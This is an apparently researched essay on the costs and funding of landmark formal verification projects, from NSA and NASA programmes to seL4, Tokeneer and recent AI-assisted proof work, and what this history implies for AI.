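# Who paid for the landmark successes of formal verification, and what this implies for AI

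## What formal verification costs and who can pay for it

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system satisfies a specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers every input, but only for the properties in the specification.

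Researchers have used proofs to help build secure systems for at least five decades, according to Murray and van Oorschot (2018) in *BP*, a paper on what such proofs do and do not establish. The method never became ordinary engineering practice. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) looks back on twelve years in the field and finds only "islands of success" before the recent advances in AI. His examples are Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Microsoft paid for its own tool, while public research institutes in Australia and France produced seL4 and CompCert, respectively.

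### What a proof establishes

Binary search is a small enough program to show the whole idea. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, throwing away the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. At each round the program holds two positions, low and high, and computes a third:

middle = (low + high) / 2, rounded down

A sensible specification for this line is that the middle stays within the range, meaning that low ≤ middle ≤ high whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high. The proof is short. Since low ≤ high, the sum low + high lies between low + low and high + high, and halving all three gives low ≤ middle ≤ high.

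The line is still wrong. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which limits them to a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If low and high both equal that maximum, their sum is too large to fit and wraps round to −2, so the "middle" comes out as −1. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the binary search in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had this bug, even though Bentley had proved the search correct and then tested it. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 instead avoids the bug. *A survey of binary search* recounts programmers' later arguments over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or the integer type. The short proof above is valid for integers of unlimited size, which computers do not have.

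There are three main families of technique, and each deals with this line differently.

In interactive proof, a person (or, lately, an AI system) writes the argument in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and the computer checks every step. Once the author declares that the numbers have 32 bits, the argument above fails, because the wrapped sum can be smaller than low + low. The author must then change the code or add an assumption, for instance that the list has no more than a billion entries. Interactive proof can handle an argument however intricate it is, but the author has to supply the whole argument.

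Model checking is an automatic search through all reachable states of a model for a violation of the property. The midpoint line alone has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ valid pairs of low and high, too many to try one by one, so modern tools describe whole sets of states with logical formulas and pass these to a solver. *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, an example in Haskell's code archive Hackage, analyzes the midpoint line this way, and the tool returns a specific pair of inputs that overflows, without anyone having to think of it first. But the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components in a system.

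Static analysis examines code without running it, and a sound analyser catches every error of the class it covers. A simple analyser might record only that low and high each lie between 0 and 2,147,483,647. It would correctly raise an alarm where the code adds them, because the sum can exceed the limit. But it would also raise a false alarm at the repaired line, because it has not recorded that low never exceeds high. Engineers must then sort the false alarms from the real ones or pay for a more precise analyser.

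A formal proof is about a model of the system, whichever technique is used. Murray and van Oorschot compare the proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, and give the seL4 kernel as an example. In November 2012, the seL4 team finished proving that the kernel stops information from leaking between separated programs. The proof took 3.5 person-years (a person-year is one person's work for one year). Within a month after the team wrote up the theorem's limits, a colleague found a possible leak through a piece of processor state that the model had left out. The proof was still valid, but the team had to extend the model.

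Formal verification gives a buyer a conditional guarantee, and the buyer needs experts to judge the conditions, which affects who will pay for it. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported needing about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. Few customers can study a theorem this closely before signing a contract.

### Where the money goes

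The best cost records come from seL4, mostly from the people who built it. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts design, documentation, implementation and verification at about 25 person-years, and estimates that a second attempt would take fewer than 10. The difference is one-time work on research, new tools and new proof libraries. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system that runs on seL4, gives a lower figure of about 12 person-years, or $350 per line for 8,500 lines of code. A blog post by the kernel's developers, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), gives under $400 per line, two to three times the cost of a comparable unverified kernel, and notes that this excludes the one-time investment in tools. Anyone quoting a price for verification should specify which of these figures they mean. By the group's own estimate,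 more than half of the original effort went into things that later projects, including other people's, could reuse.

Outsiders tend to underrate the work of writing the specification. The software engineer Anthony Hall once argued that the mathematics of specification is easy for any practising engineer, but Donaldson has found it harder. Mistakes also survive into finished specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on funding choices in this area, cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real-world libraries, including an Amazon Web Services encryption library.

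The next step is to write the proof. CompCert has about 42,000 lines written in its proof assistant. About 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define what the programming languages mean, and the other 32,000 are proof. seL4 has a higher ratio of proof to code, with around 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

Size makes this worse. Studies of seL4 that *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, brings together found that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, and that the length of a proof rises with the square of the size of the property. If specifications grow in step with code, as they roughly did for parts of seL4, then effort grows with the square of code size. The cyber resilience essay turns this into a rule of thumb, with seL4 as its reference point of 20 person-years for 10,000 lines:

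effort in person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)²

By this formula, a program of 100,000 lines would need 2,000 person-years. Ten separate modules of 10,000 lines each would need 200 in total, if something reliable keeps the modules apart. This is an argument for building small and starting with a microkernel (a minimal operating system core that keeps other programs apart and controls how they communicate). The formula is based on a single system, as the essay acknowledges, so it isn't a sound basis for a budget, but it does suggest why early projects chose small targets.

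Maintenance is a continuing cost. Adding one feature to seL4 led to about a person-year of re-verification. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted this kind of problem in 1979, writing that constant change in real programs "sounds the death knell for verification". It also occurs with more automatic methods. Donaldson notes that engineers at Amazon Web Services have seen verified code fail verification after small and apparently unrelated edits, which sometimes delayed deployment.

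These costs are hard to forecast. Murray and van Oorschot point to a lack of reliable methods for predicting them, and Donaldson writes that a person working in a proof assistant never knows how close they are to finishing. Anyone who offers a fixed price therefore risks losing money. There may also be no customers for the finished software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but most developers kept using OpenSSL, an unverified alternative with a different programming interface.

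AI has changed the cost of writing proofs more than any other cost of verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts that project's output at a billion lines of Rocq. In a neighbouring field, *EconCSLib* (2026) reports about $16,000 of AI use to formalise 13 research papers in economics and computation, with about five more in progress. Using AI works because a proof checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so an unreliable author does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics of verification altogether.

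But the checker cannot detect a wrong specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells that expertise, but Donaldson, who does not sell it, gives the same warning. He also expects AI to make tools cheaper to build and proofs cheaper to repair, which would cut the one-time and continuing costs as well. The old person-year figures are therefore a poor guide to prices in late 2026, though they are good evidence about why past funders behaved as they did.

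All of this is AI-assisted verification, which uses AI to write specifications, code or proofs for ordinary software and hardware. It differs from verification of AI, which means proving properties of an AI model or of a system that contains one. Cheaper proofs help to verify AI only once somebody can state what to prove.

### Ways of paying

Public money reaches verification by four main routes and private money by another four.

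| Route | What the payer gets | What tends to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Block funding (public) | An institute that works for several years without being tied to one project | A change of government or of priorities |
| Research grant (public) | New results from one proposed project | The end date |
| Mission contract (public) | A stated technical result by a deadline | Delivery, or failure to deliver |
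| Procurement (public) | A working system, with proof if the buyer demands or rewards it | Completion of the purchase |
| In-house spending (private) | Fewer faults in the company's own products | A new budget or a departing team |
| Tool sales (private) | For the customer, a tool or service to use on its own code | Too few customers |
| Venture capital (private) | A share in a firm that may grow large | Slow growth |
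| Philanthropy (private) | A benefit the donor wants others to have | A change in the donor's interests |

These funding routes suit different costs. Grant committees look for new results, which maintaining an old proof does not produce. Tlool building fares little better because, in Donaldson's view, academic computer science values it less than it should. Block funding can pay for both maintenance and tools, because the institute decides how to spend it. A mission contract pays for a demonstration, and the contractor may lose interest in maintaining it after the last payment. Some funding also falls between these categories. Donaldson's current project has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, under a call for production-grade components with machine-checked proofs, which makes the grant close to a mission contract.

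Procurement depends on rules as much as on prices. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products against a security standard before sale or use, requires a formally verified design at its highest level. A proof can therefore give a vendor access to government departments that may buy only certified products.

Private payers have to expect a return. Galois has long sold formal methods, and its *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* says, "No one cares about correctness." A few tests find a few bugs right away, and most developers are content with that. Investors seem more hopeful, and Keles describes a steep rise in the number of verification start-ups during 2026. Foundations have also become involved. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* traces the firm's method for checking cryptographic code to a collaboration with the Ethereum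 Foundation. This is philanthropy, but the foundation has a stake in the outcome because it supports the network that depends on such code.

### The thesis and the attribution problem

The thesis to test is that the landmark successes of formal verification needed public money that lasted through years with nothing to sell, because commercial incentives rarely sustained the work. The economic reason to expect this is that every user of a widely used open-source library gains when one party pays to verify it, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

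Several findings would count against the thesis that these successes needed long-term, flexible public funding. The most damaging would be companies that paid for proofs of similar depth out of their own budgets and kept paying as the code changed. Evidence that the public successes came from short contracts with hard deadlines would also weaken it, since the funding would then have been public but not long-term or flexible. If private customers regularly took over once the tools existed, the thesis would apply only to the one-time costs. Public projects that ended with a fine proof and no users would not count against it, because they show only that public money was not enough.

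The choice of cases can also be misleading. Most lists of landmarks are drawn up by academics, who publish their work, whereas a company that proves part of a chip or a payment system correct may not tell anyone. The visible record therefore probably overstates the share of verification that was publicly funded.

A harder problem is that even a complete record of payments would not show whether the work would have happened without them. A government grant may pay for work that a company was about to do anyway, or bring it forward by a few years. Most projects also have several funders, and a list of them does not show how much credit each deserves. Donaldson's acknowledgements, which cover work across his career, list a European Union project, two British research council grants, two Amazon awards, a gift from Google and the ARIA grant. His GPUVerify, a tool for checking programs that run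 on graphics processors, came from a team at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research and relied on two existing software frameworks.

A recent case from mathematics shows the same difficulty more clearly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London received £1 million to run a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. Anthropic's AI agents then finished the job in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives an illustrative figure of about $300,000 for the run at list prices, not its true cost. The company paid for the run, but mathematicians had already spent years developing the methods for encoding such a proof, as Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem* acknowledges. We can't tell from the spending how far the run would have got without those methods.

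Changes in funding give better evidence of whether the work depended on public money. If a public body withdraws, no company steps in and the work stops, the case for dependence is fairly strong, although the work may have been ending anyway. The case is much weaker if the same people carry on under a private employer. Where the funding didn't change, the best available substitute is what a company with a similar problem and no subsidy chose to do.

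## The National Security Agency and the US market for proved-secure systems

The US military was the first large customer for proofs about computer security. It paid for them directly in the 1970s, then tried in the 1980s to get computer companies to pay for them in the hope of government sales. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) give a detailed history of both approaches in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, and MacKenzie returned to the subject in the book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Steven Lipner, who worked on the Air Force's early security research and later ran and cancelled the best-known commercial project, covers the same years in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

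### The first research money

Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once, created a security problem for the military because some users might lack clearance for data that others were using. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, told a conference that operating systems had to treat every user's program as hostile. He thought a properly designed system would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimal one. A more pessimistic Air Force panel estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme.

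The panel adopted an idea from Major Roger Schell, the officer who had commissioned it. Designers would put all the security functions into a small "security kernel", so that mistakes elsewhere in the operating system could not break security. Somebody could then check the kernel against a mathematical definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, wrote that definition with Air Force money. It has two main rules:

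- A program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
- A program that reads one file and writes to another may write only to a file classified at least as high as the one it reads.

The second rule stops a program with hidden malicious code from copying top-secret data into an unclassified file. The proof shows by induction that the system can never reach a state that breaks either rule. The system starts in a state that obeys both, and every operation the kernel allows leads from one such state to another.

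Real systems needed exceptions to the rules. A program that manages a shared printer has to read top-secret documents and also write to the queue for unclassified ones, which breaks the second rule. Designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that each one leaked nothing. Programs could also pass information in ways the rules didn't cover, for instance by holding a file open to signal a 1 or leaving it alone to signal a 0. Developers could slow these "covert channels" but could not remove them all.

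Air Force funding ended in 1976. Lipner writes that some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that they never fully funded Schell's main project, a kernel-based version of the Multics operating system. Honeywell had been sharing the cost but did not finish the system alone. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA (now DARPA), rather than a company, then paid to keep security research going.

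### PSOS, KSOS and Gypsy

From 1973 the NSA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to design the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS. The formal specification ran to 400 pages. In 1980 the project's report suggested reading the name as "potentially secure operating system", because the design and code had not yet been rigorously proved. ARPA funded or co-funded KSOS, in which the contractor Ford Aerospace tried to put a security kernel under the Unix operating system and produce something the military could deploy. ARPA also funded a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its developers verified 35 to 40 percent of it and said they could do the rest with enough resources, but they never finished.

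One early project that did finish was the verification of the Encrypted Packet Interface, a network security program. Developers verified its code using Gypsy, a system for writing programs and proving them correct, which Donald Good's group at the University of Texas at Austin had built. Highly trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. The program had over 4,000 lines, so at that rate it would have taken roughly three to nine person-years. Fewer than 200 people were thought to have the necessary skills.

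The Department of Defense also tried to buy a proved system. In late 1976 it awarded the contract for Autodin II, a secure military network, to a team that offered a security kernel and formal verification. But the request for proposals did not adequately define "kernel" or specify what the verification had to include, and a court fight followed over the meaning of "formal specification". The system was two and a half years late when the department cancelled it in 1982 and chose a more conventional network with encryption.

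Most of these projects failed as products, but they were more successful at supporting people and tools. SRI's grants helped support Robert Boyer, who built an influential automatic theorem prover with J Strother Moore, and later work on PSOS contributed to the proof assistant PVS. The NSA's share is hard to measure, partly because the agency did not let researchers name it as the source of their grants, so the published record of who paid for early verification may understate its role.

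### The Orange Book and class A1

Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. He wanted security in the ordinary products that companies sold to everyone, so he pushed for the government to stop commissioning special systems and publish security criteria instead. Companies would build products to meet the criteria, and a government centre would evaluate them. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981, and in 1983 it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

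The book graded systems from D, the lowest class, up to A1. To reach A1, a vendor had to write a formal model of its security policy and a formal specification of the system's design. It also had to show that the two were consistent, using a verification tool approved by the centre and a mixture of formal and informal arguments. The vendor did not have to prove that the code matched the specification. Early drafts included a class A2 that required this, but the final version left it out because the tools of the time could not handle programs as large as a security kernel.

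Boyer and Moore had seen government projects in which one team wrote the code while another, working separately, wrote the specification and checked it for security. In 1985 they called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who led much of SRI's work, defended proving only the design. He said that by the time anyone had evaluated a product from top to bottom, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead, and that a proof of the code was worthless if the specification was wrong.

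The definition of security was also disputed. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a "System Z" that answers any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. Nobody can then read a file above their clearance, because no file has a high classification. McLean argued that this system would count as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem. Specialists still disagreed about whether this refuted the model, so a buyer of an A1 system was paying for a proof that the system met a definition of security that experts did not agree on.

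The criteria came with no binding commitment to buy. Officials kept telling vendors that the government needed high-security systems, and the centre's staff assumed that vendors would rush to build them and customers would buy them. One industry participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers often asked for strong security in requests for proposals but then waived or weakened the requirement.

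Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor that ARPA had helped to fund, got the first A1 rating in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even on it. Lipner counted 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions, and only four were at A1.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation made the most ambitious commercial attempt at a proved-secure system. It conceived the project in 1981, completed a favorable feasibility study in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. The system, a kernel for Digital's then widely used VAX computers, was meant to let people with different security clearances share one machine. To guard against sabotage, Digital kept the development computer off the company network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

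The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, about five times the size of SCOMP's kernel. The formal specification would have had more than 12,000 lines, but the team never completed it. The developers admitted that the proof work and the programming were not as closely linked as they should have been, but they were still confident of an A1 rating. Full field tests with outside users began in late 1989 and went well. Digital cancelled the product in 1990 without having put it on sale.

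Lipner, the manager responsible, attributed the decision to an insufficient market. Some colleagues thought there were enough potential users, and Lipner has an obvious interest in defending the decision, but his explanation is specific. The kernel ran on hardware that was near the end of its life and was slower and more expensive than newer models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Many buyers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not believe sales would ever repay the cost.

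This case counts partly against the idea that only governments will pay for such work. Digital pursued a high-assurance product for most of a decade because it expected demand. But when it had to decide whether to continue, expected demand was a weak reason to spend more. A guaranteed government order would have covered some of the risk, but the government had not placed one.

### Did the government damage its own market?

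The government was partly to blame for the weak demand, because its evaluations were slow. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation made products expensive and out of date, buyers chose cheaper and newer ones, and low sales pushed the price up further.

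Export rules shrank the market further. Lipner called the controls on systems at A1 and B3, the class below it, "extremely onerous", and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The controls also covered the approved verification tools, because the government classed some theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment. Toolmakers had to convert their programs to run on Multics, which the evaluation centre used, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Walker complained that the conversion work took up everyone's energy without advancing the technology.

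These complaints are well founded, but they don't explain all of the weak demand. When Honeywell considered a new version of SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring in at most 5 percent more business than B3, so the company aimed for B3 and gave up further formal work. Both classes faced the same export controls and the same evaluation centre, so the estimate is a rough measure of how little customers would pay for the proof itself. Banks didn't make up for the weak demand, because they cared more about unauthorized changes to data than about leaks between levels of clearance.

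A firmer rule for a lower security rating got better results. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2, a class that called for features such as access controls and activity logs but no proof. Completed C2 evaluations rose from 12 by 1990 to 32 by 1998. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so government buyers could hardly avoid a C2 product. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway, and concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good.

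### Common Criteria and the AAMP7

European governments thought the Orange Book was badly designed because it tied strong assurance to elaborate security functions. A simple device could not earn a high rating, however thoroughly its makers had verified it. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in 1999, largely separated assurance from security functions. A vendor can choose a short list of functions and have them evaluated at any of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

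The AAMP7, a microprocessor from the US avionics company Rockwell Collins, shows why this suited formal verification. The chip divides its time and memory among separate partitions, so programs handling data of different classifications can share it without affecting one another. The partitioning is done in microcode, the low-level instructions that control the hardware, and is small compared with an operating system. Rockwell Collins used ACL2, a descendant of Boyer and Moore's prover, to prove that the microcode keeps the partitions apart. Partly because of that proof, the NSA certified the chip in 2005 to handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time. The certificate was directly useful to Rockwell Collins, which put the chip in its own military products, whereas SCOMP's makers had needed to find outside buyers for a whole computer system.

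Confidence in evaluations of larger products declined. From the late 1990s, researchers kept finding flaws in certified products, which withstood attacks no better than uncertified ones. In 2014 the US body that runs the Common Criteria scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It limited these evaluations to tests of particular features.

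### The Tokeneer experiment

The NSA also paid to find out whether high assurance had to be so expensive. It chose Tokeneer, a research system that controls entry to a secure room by checking a smartcard and a fingerprint. It commissioned the British company Praxis to rebuild one part of the system, with EAL5 as the target, and to record the effort and the defects. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Two of its authors were NSA employees.

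Praxis first wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, then checked that it had the required security properties and refined it into a more detailed design. The engineers wrote the core program in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language with annotations that tools can check against the code. The NSA, as the customer, had to review the Z specification. This could have been a serious obstacle, but people could learn to read Z adequately in a few days, and the NSA paired one person fluent in it with others who understood the security problem.

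| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Core program | 9,939 lines |
| Annotations and comments | 16,564 lines |
| Total effort | 260 person-days over one year |
| Core productivity, whole project | 38 lines a day |
| Core productivity, coding only | 203 lines a day |
| Core defects found by independent testers | 0 |

Those 260 days are a little over one person-year, compared with about 25 for the similarly sized seL4 kernel. But the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's code does, while Praxis combined proofs of particular properties with reviews and tests. Praxis's figure also leaves out much of the work. *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004), a set of slides from Praxis Critical Systems, lists three people from the NSA and two from the testing company SPRE alongside the three Praxis engineers, all part-time. Testing took only 4 percent of the recorded effort,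 whereas Praxis's projects normally spend about 25 percent on it. With the normal share of testing, the total would be roughly 330 person-days, or 30 lines a day, which is still several times the rate achieved with Gypsy.

In 2008 the NSA let anyone download the code, specifications and proofs. The computer scientist Tony Hoare called the project a milestone in bringing program verification to industry, according to Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008). Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, was less impressed after reading a small part of the code. One passage repeated nearly the same line for each of 17 log files, which made the code harder to maintain and inflated the count of lines written per day. A project summary from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, lists four defects discovered since delivery, a low rate of about one for every 2,500 lines.

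The proofs needed further work as the SPARK language changed. Praxis's successor Altran and AdaCore translated the code to a new version in 2013 and 2014, which left 234 checks unproved. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes later reducing these to 39, each with a written justification from an engineer. AdaCore then planted four security flaws in the code, including a back door, and the tools found all of them. A private company thus maintained a publicly funded proof, but it had a commercial reason to do so, since it distributes Tokeneer as an example with its product.

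The agency has also paid for tools for its own use. Around 2000 the US company Galois began developing the language Cryptol for the NSA. Cryptographers can write an algorithm in Cryptol almost as they would in mathematics, and tools can then check whether an implementation computes the same result as the Cryptol version for every possible input of a given size. Because the NSA needed Cryptol for its own cryptographic work, the project did not depend on selling it to other customers. Galois released a version to the public in 2008 and made the language open source in 2014.

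## NASA's formal methods groups and aircraft software

NASA's interest in formal verification began with aircraft. In the early 1970s its engineers expected future airliners to rely so heavily on computers that a crew could not take over if the computers failed. NASA therefore wanted flight control computers to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testing cannot confirm such a figure. Butler, Carreño and colleagues calculate in *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (2002) that demonstrating it even for a one-hour flight would take more than a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years.

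Three NASA centres took up formal verification. Langley Research Center in Virginia concentrated on aircraft, Ames Research Center in California on tools for checking software, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), also in California, on spacecraft.

### Langley and the SIFT computer

In 1973 NASA asked SRI, which was also designing PSOS for the NSA, to build an experimental computer that could control an aircraft's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The computer, SIFT, ran each task on at least three of its identical processors and took the majority result. Goldberg (1982) put the software at only 800 lines.

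Majority voting works only if the healthy processors vote on the same data. A faulty part can send different values to different processors, and the healthy ones may then disagree. SRI's researchers called this the Byzantine generals problem. They proved that a system using ordinary messages needs at least four processors to survive one such fault.

NASA also paid SRI to prove SIFT correct. SRI wrote a series of specifications, from overall goals down to conditions on the Pascal code, and tried to prove that each level implied the one above. In July 1983 Langley brought about 20 advocates and sceptics to Atlanta to examine the result. They included DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three critics who attacked program verification in 1979.

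NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) reports that the proof work had exposed four design faults, and that SRI could not think of any test that would have found them. It also reports that nobody had correctly completed the proof that the code matched the design, and that the delivered software already differed from the verified version. SRI had published claims that the proof extended down to the Pascal program, apart from one unfinished part, and the panel called these claims "strongly misleading". SRI replied that the project was meant to advance verification, not to prove SIFT.

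Ricky Butler, who monitored the contract for NASA, wrote in *Formal Methods at NASA Langley* (2002) that SIFT counted as a failure because it missed its main objective, but that it produced important results on Byzantine faults and on keeping the clocks of separate processors in step. Langley kept paying after the bad review, and Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987) reported further SIFT proofs. A funder that wanted only a proved flight computer would have had good reason to stop in 1983.

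### PVS and the AAMP5 processor

*Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1993) describes SRI's next work with Langley, on proofs about fault-tolerant computers. The lessons helped shape PVS, SRI's proof assistant. Langley then paid for additions to PVS for about a decade, including a notation for tables and a way to run specifications as programs. Langley's own staff wrote libraries of proved facts about trigonometry, calculus and graphs, and taught PVS to engineers from companies such as Rockwell Collins and Honeywell.

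The Langley group was small. *NASA Langley Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods*, an earlier overview, counts five civil servants plus contractors from three organisations. The 2002 overview has ten authors, three of them from an affiliated institute. According to that overview, the group could not work with as many companies as it wanted. By then, four NASA programmes funded the group, two of them run by Ames, so it did not have block funding in the strict sense. Continuity came from permanent staff such as Butler, who was still there 19 years after the SIFT review.

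Langley planned to reach industry by finding a willing company and paying specialists to try formal methods on one of its real designs, in the hope that the company would then start its own programme. The best-documented trial began in 1993 with the AAMP5, a Rockwell Collins microprocessor for uses such as cockpit displays. The chip had about 500,000 transistors, while earlier verified designs had tens of thousands. NASA and the company jointly sponsored the work, and engineers from SRI and Rockwell's Collins division carried it out.

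Each AAMP5 instruction runs as a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode. The team described the processor in PVS at two levels, the one a programmer sees and the one at which data moves between registers. For each instruction they then had to prove:

abs(iₙ(… i₁(m) …)) = I(abs(m))

Here m is the state of the hardware, i₁ to iₙ are the microcode steps, I is the instruction as the programmer understands it, and abs translates a hardware state into the programmer's view. The equation means that running the microcode and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the instruction. The real proofs also had to allow for pipelining, in which the processor starts one instruction before finishing the last.

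*Formal Verification of the AAMP5 Microprocessor* (1995) gives the hours for each task. The totals below come from adding up its entries.

| Work | Collins hours | SRI hours |
|---|---|---|
| Management and training | 248 | 68 |
| Specifying the programmer's view | 675 | 480 |
| Specifying the hardware | 479 | 640 |
| Proofs | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 1,402 | 1,988 |

The team specified 108 of the processor's 209 instructions and proved 11. The project took 308 hours per proved instruction, but adding another would take less time than that average because the hardware specification covered the whole design. Specification took two-thirds of the total hours. Proving individual instructions took only 240 hours, or about 22 hours each.

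The team found four errors in the microcode. Two concerned what happens when the processor's stack, a working area of memory, overflows. Engineers noticed them while writing the specification, because the reference manual was unclear about these cases, and corrected them before making the first chips. Collins had planted the other two to test the method. One was a real mistake that Collins had already discovered by other means, and the other was meant to escape reviews, tests and simulation. SRI found both during the proofs, which revealed no new errors.

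Collins treated the exercise as a "shadow project" and still carried out all its usual checks, so the proofs did not reduce its testing. To find out how much of the cost was a one-time expense, NASA paid for a repeat on the AAMP-FV, a simpler design that Collins never manufactured. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, a Rockwell Collins retrospective, that the work fell to about 38 hours for each of the 57 instructions proved. Reusing PVS libraries and proof methods helped, but the AAMP-FV was also designed to be easier to verify, with no pipeline and only 80 instructions.

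### Proofs about aircraft separation

By 2002 Langley was also verifying algorithms that detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. That research led to DAIDALUS, software that warns a drone's remote pilot about nearby aircraft and shows which manoeuvres would avoid them. US rules require pilots to see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, but a drone has nobody on board to look, so drones needed a mathematical definition of "well clear".

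A panel of government and other experts considered several definitions of "well clear". Langley's group proposed properties that any good definition should have and used PVS to check which candidates had them. For example, two aircraft should always agree on whether they are well clear of each other. If both keep flying straight, they should be too close during at most one period, because otherwise an alert could vanish and then return. These proofs helped the panel discard two of three definitions, according to slides from NASA.

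The group then proved the core algorithms of DAIDALUS correct. For example, they proved that the predicted interval contains a time t if and only if the two aircraft, on their projected paths, will be too close at t. The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Java and C++ programs that people use. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues describe checking the software against the model and running it on difficult encounters, which is weaker evidence than a proof of the code.

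Dutle (2024) reports in *Formal Methods in the Field Air* that DAIDALUS is now the reference implementation in DO-365, the US standard for such systems, and that the US Navy's Guardian system includes it. Manufacturers can compare their products with a reference implementation, but it does not require them to prove anything.

Langley's group also used proofs to correct a rule for reporting aircraft positions. Aircraft have only 35 bits to broadcast their position, so they send their location within a zone and the receiver works out which zone. The group modelled this method in PVS at the suggestion of a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official and found that, under the existing requirements, a receiver could pick the wrong zone and place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position. The group adjusted the requirements and then verified its own implementations of the method.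 In November 2024 it was still recruiting interns and inviting papers for its 2025 conference.

### Ames and the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was an early artificial intelligence system that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from Earth. Ames and JPL built it for Deep Space 1, a probe NASA launched in October 1998. In April and May 1997, a group at Ames used the model checker SPIN to examine part of the program that ran the plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes what they found then and what happened in space.

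The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about a week more and turned up five errors. One only wasted effort, but the other four could arise when tasks running at the same time interrupted each other at the wrong moment. One of the four worked like this:

1. A task checks a counter, sees no new events and decides to go to sleep until one arrives.
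2. Before it falls asleep, another task signals an event.
3. The first task goes to sleep anyway and misses the signal.

The group recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the probe. It stopped responding properly within a day, after achieving 70 percent of its objectives. Two tasks were each waiting for the other, because a different part of the program contained the same mistake. More than 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL had not revealed it, and neither had about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to a team member quoted by the trade journalist McHale. The mission team found the cause that day and completed the remaining objectives on the Friday.

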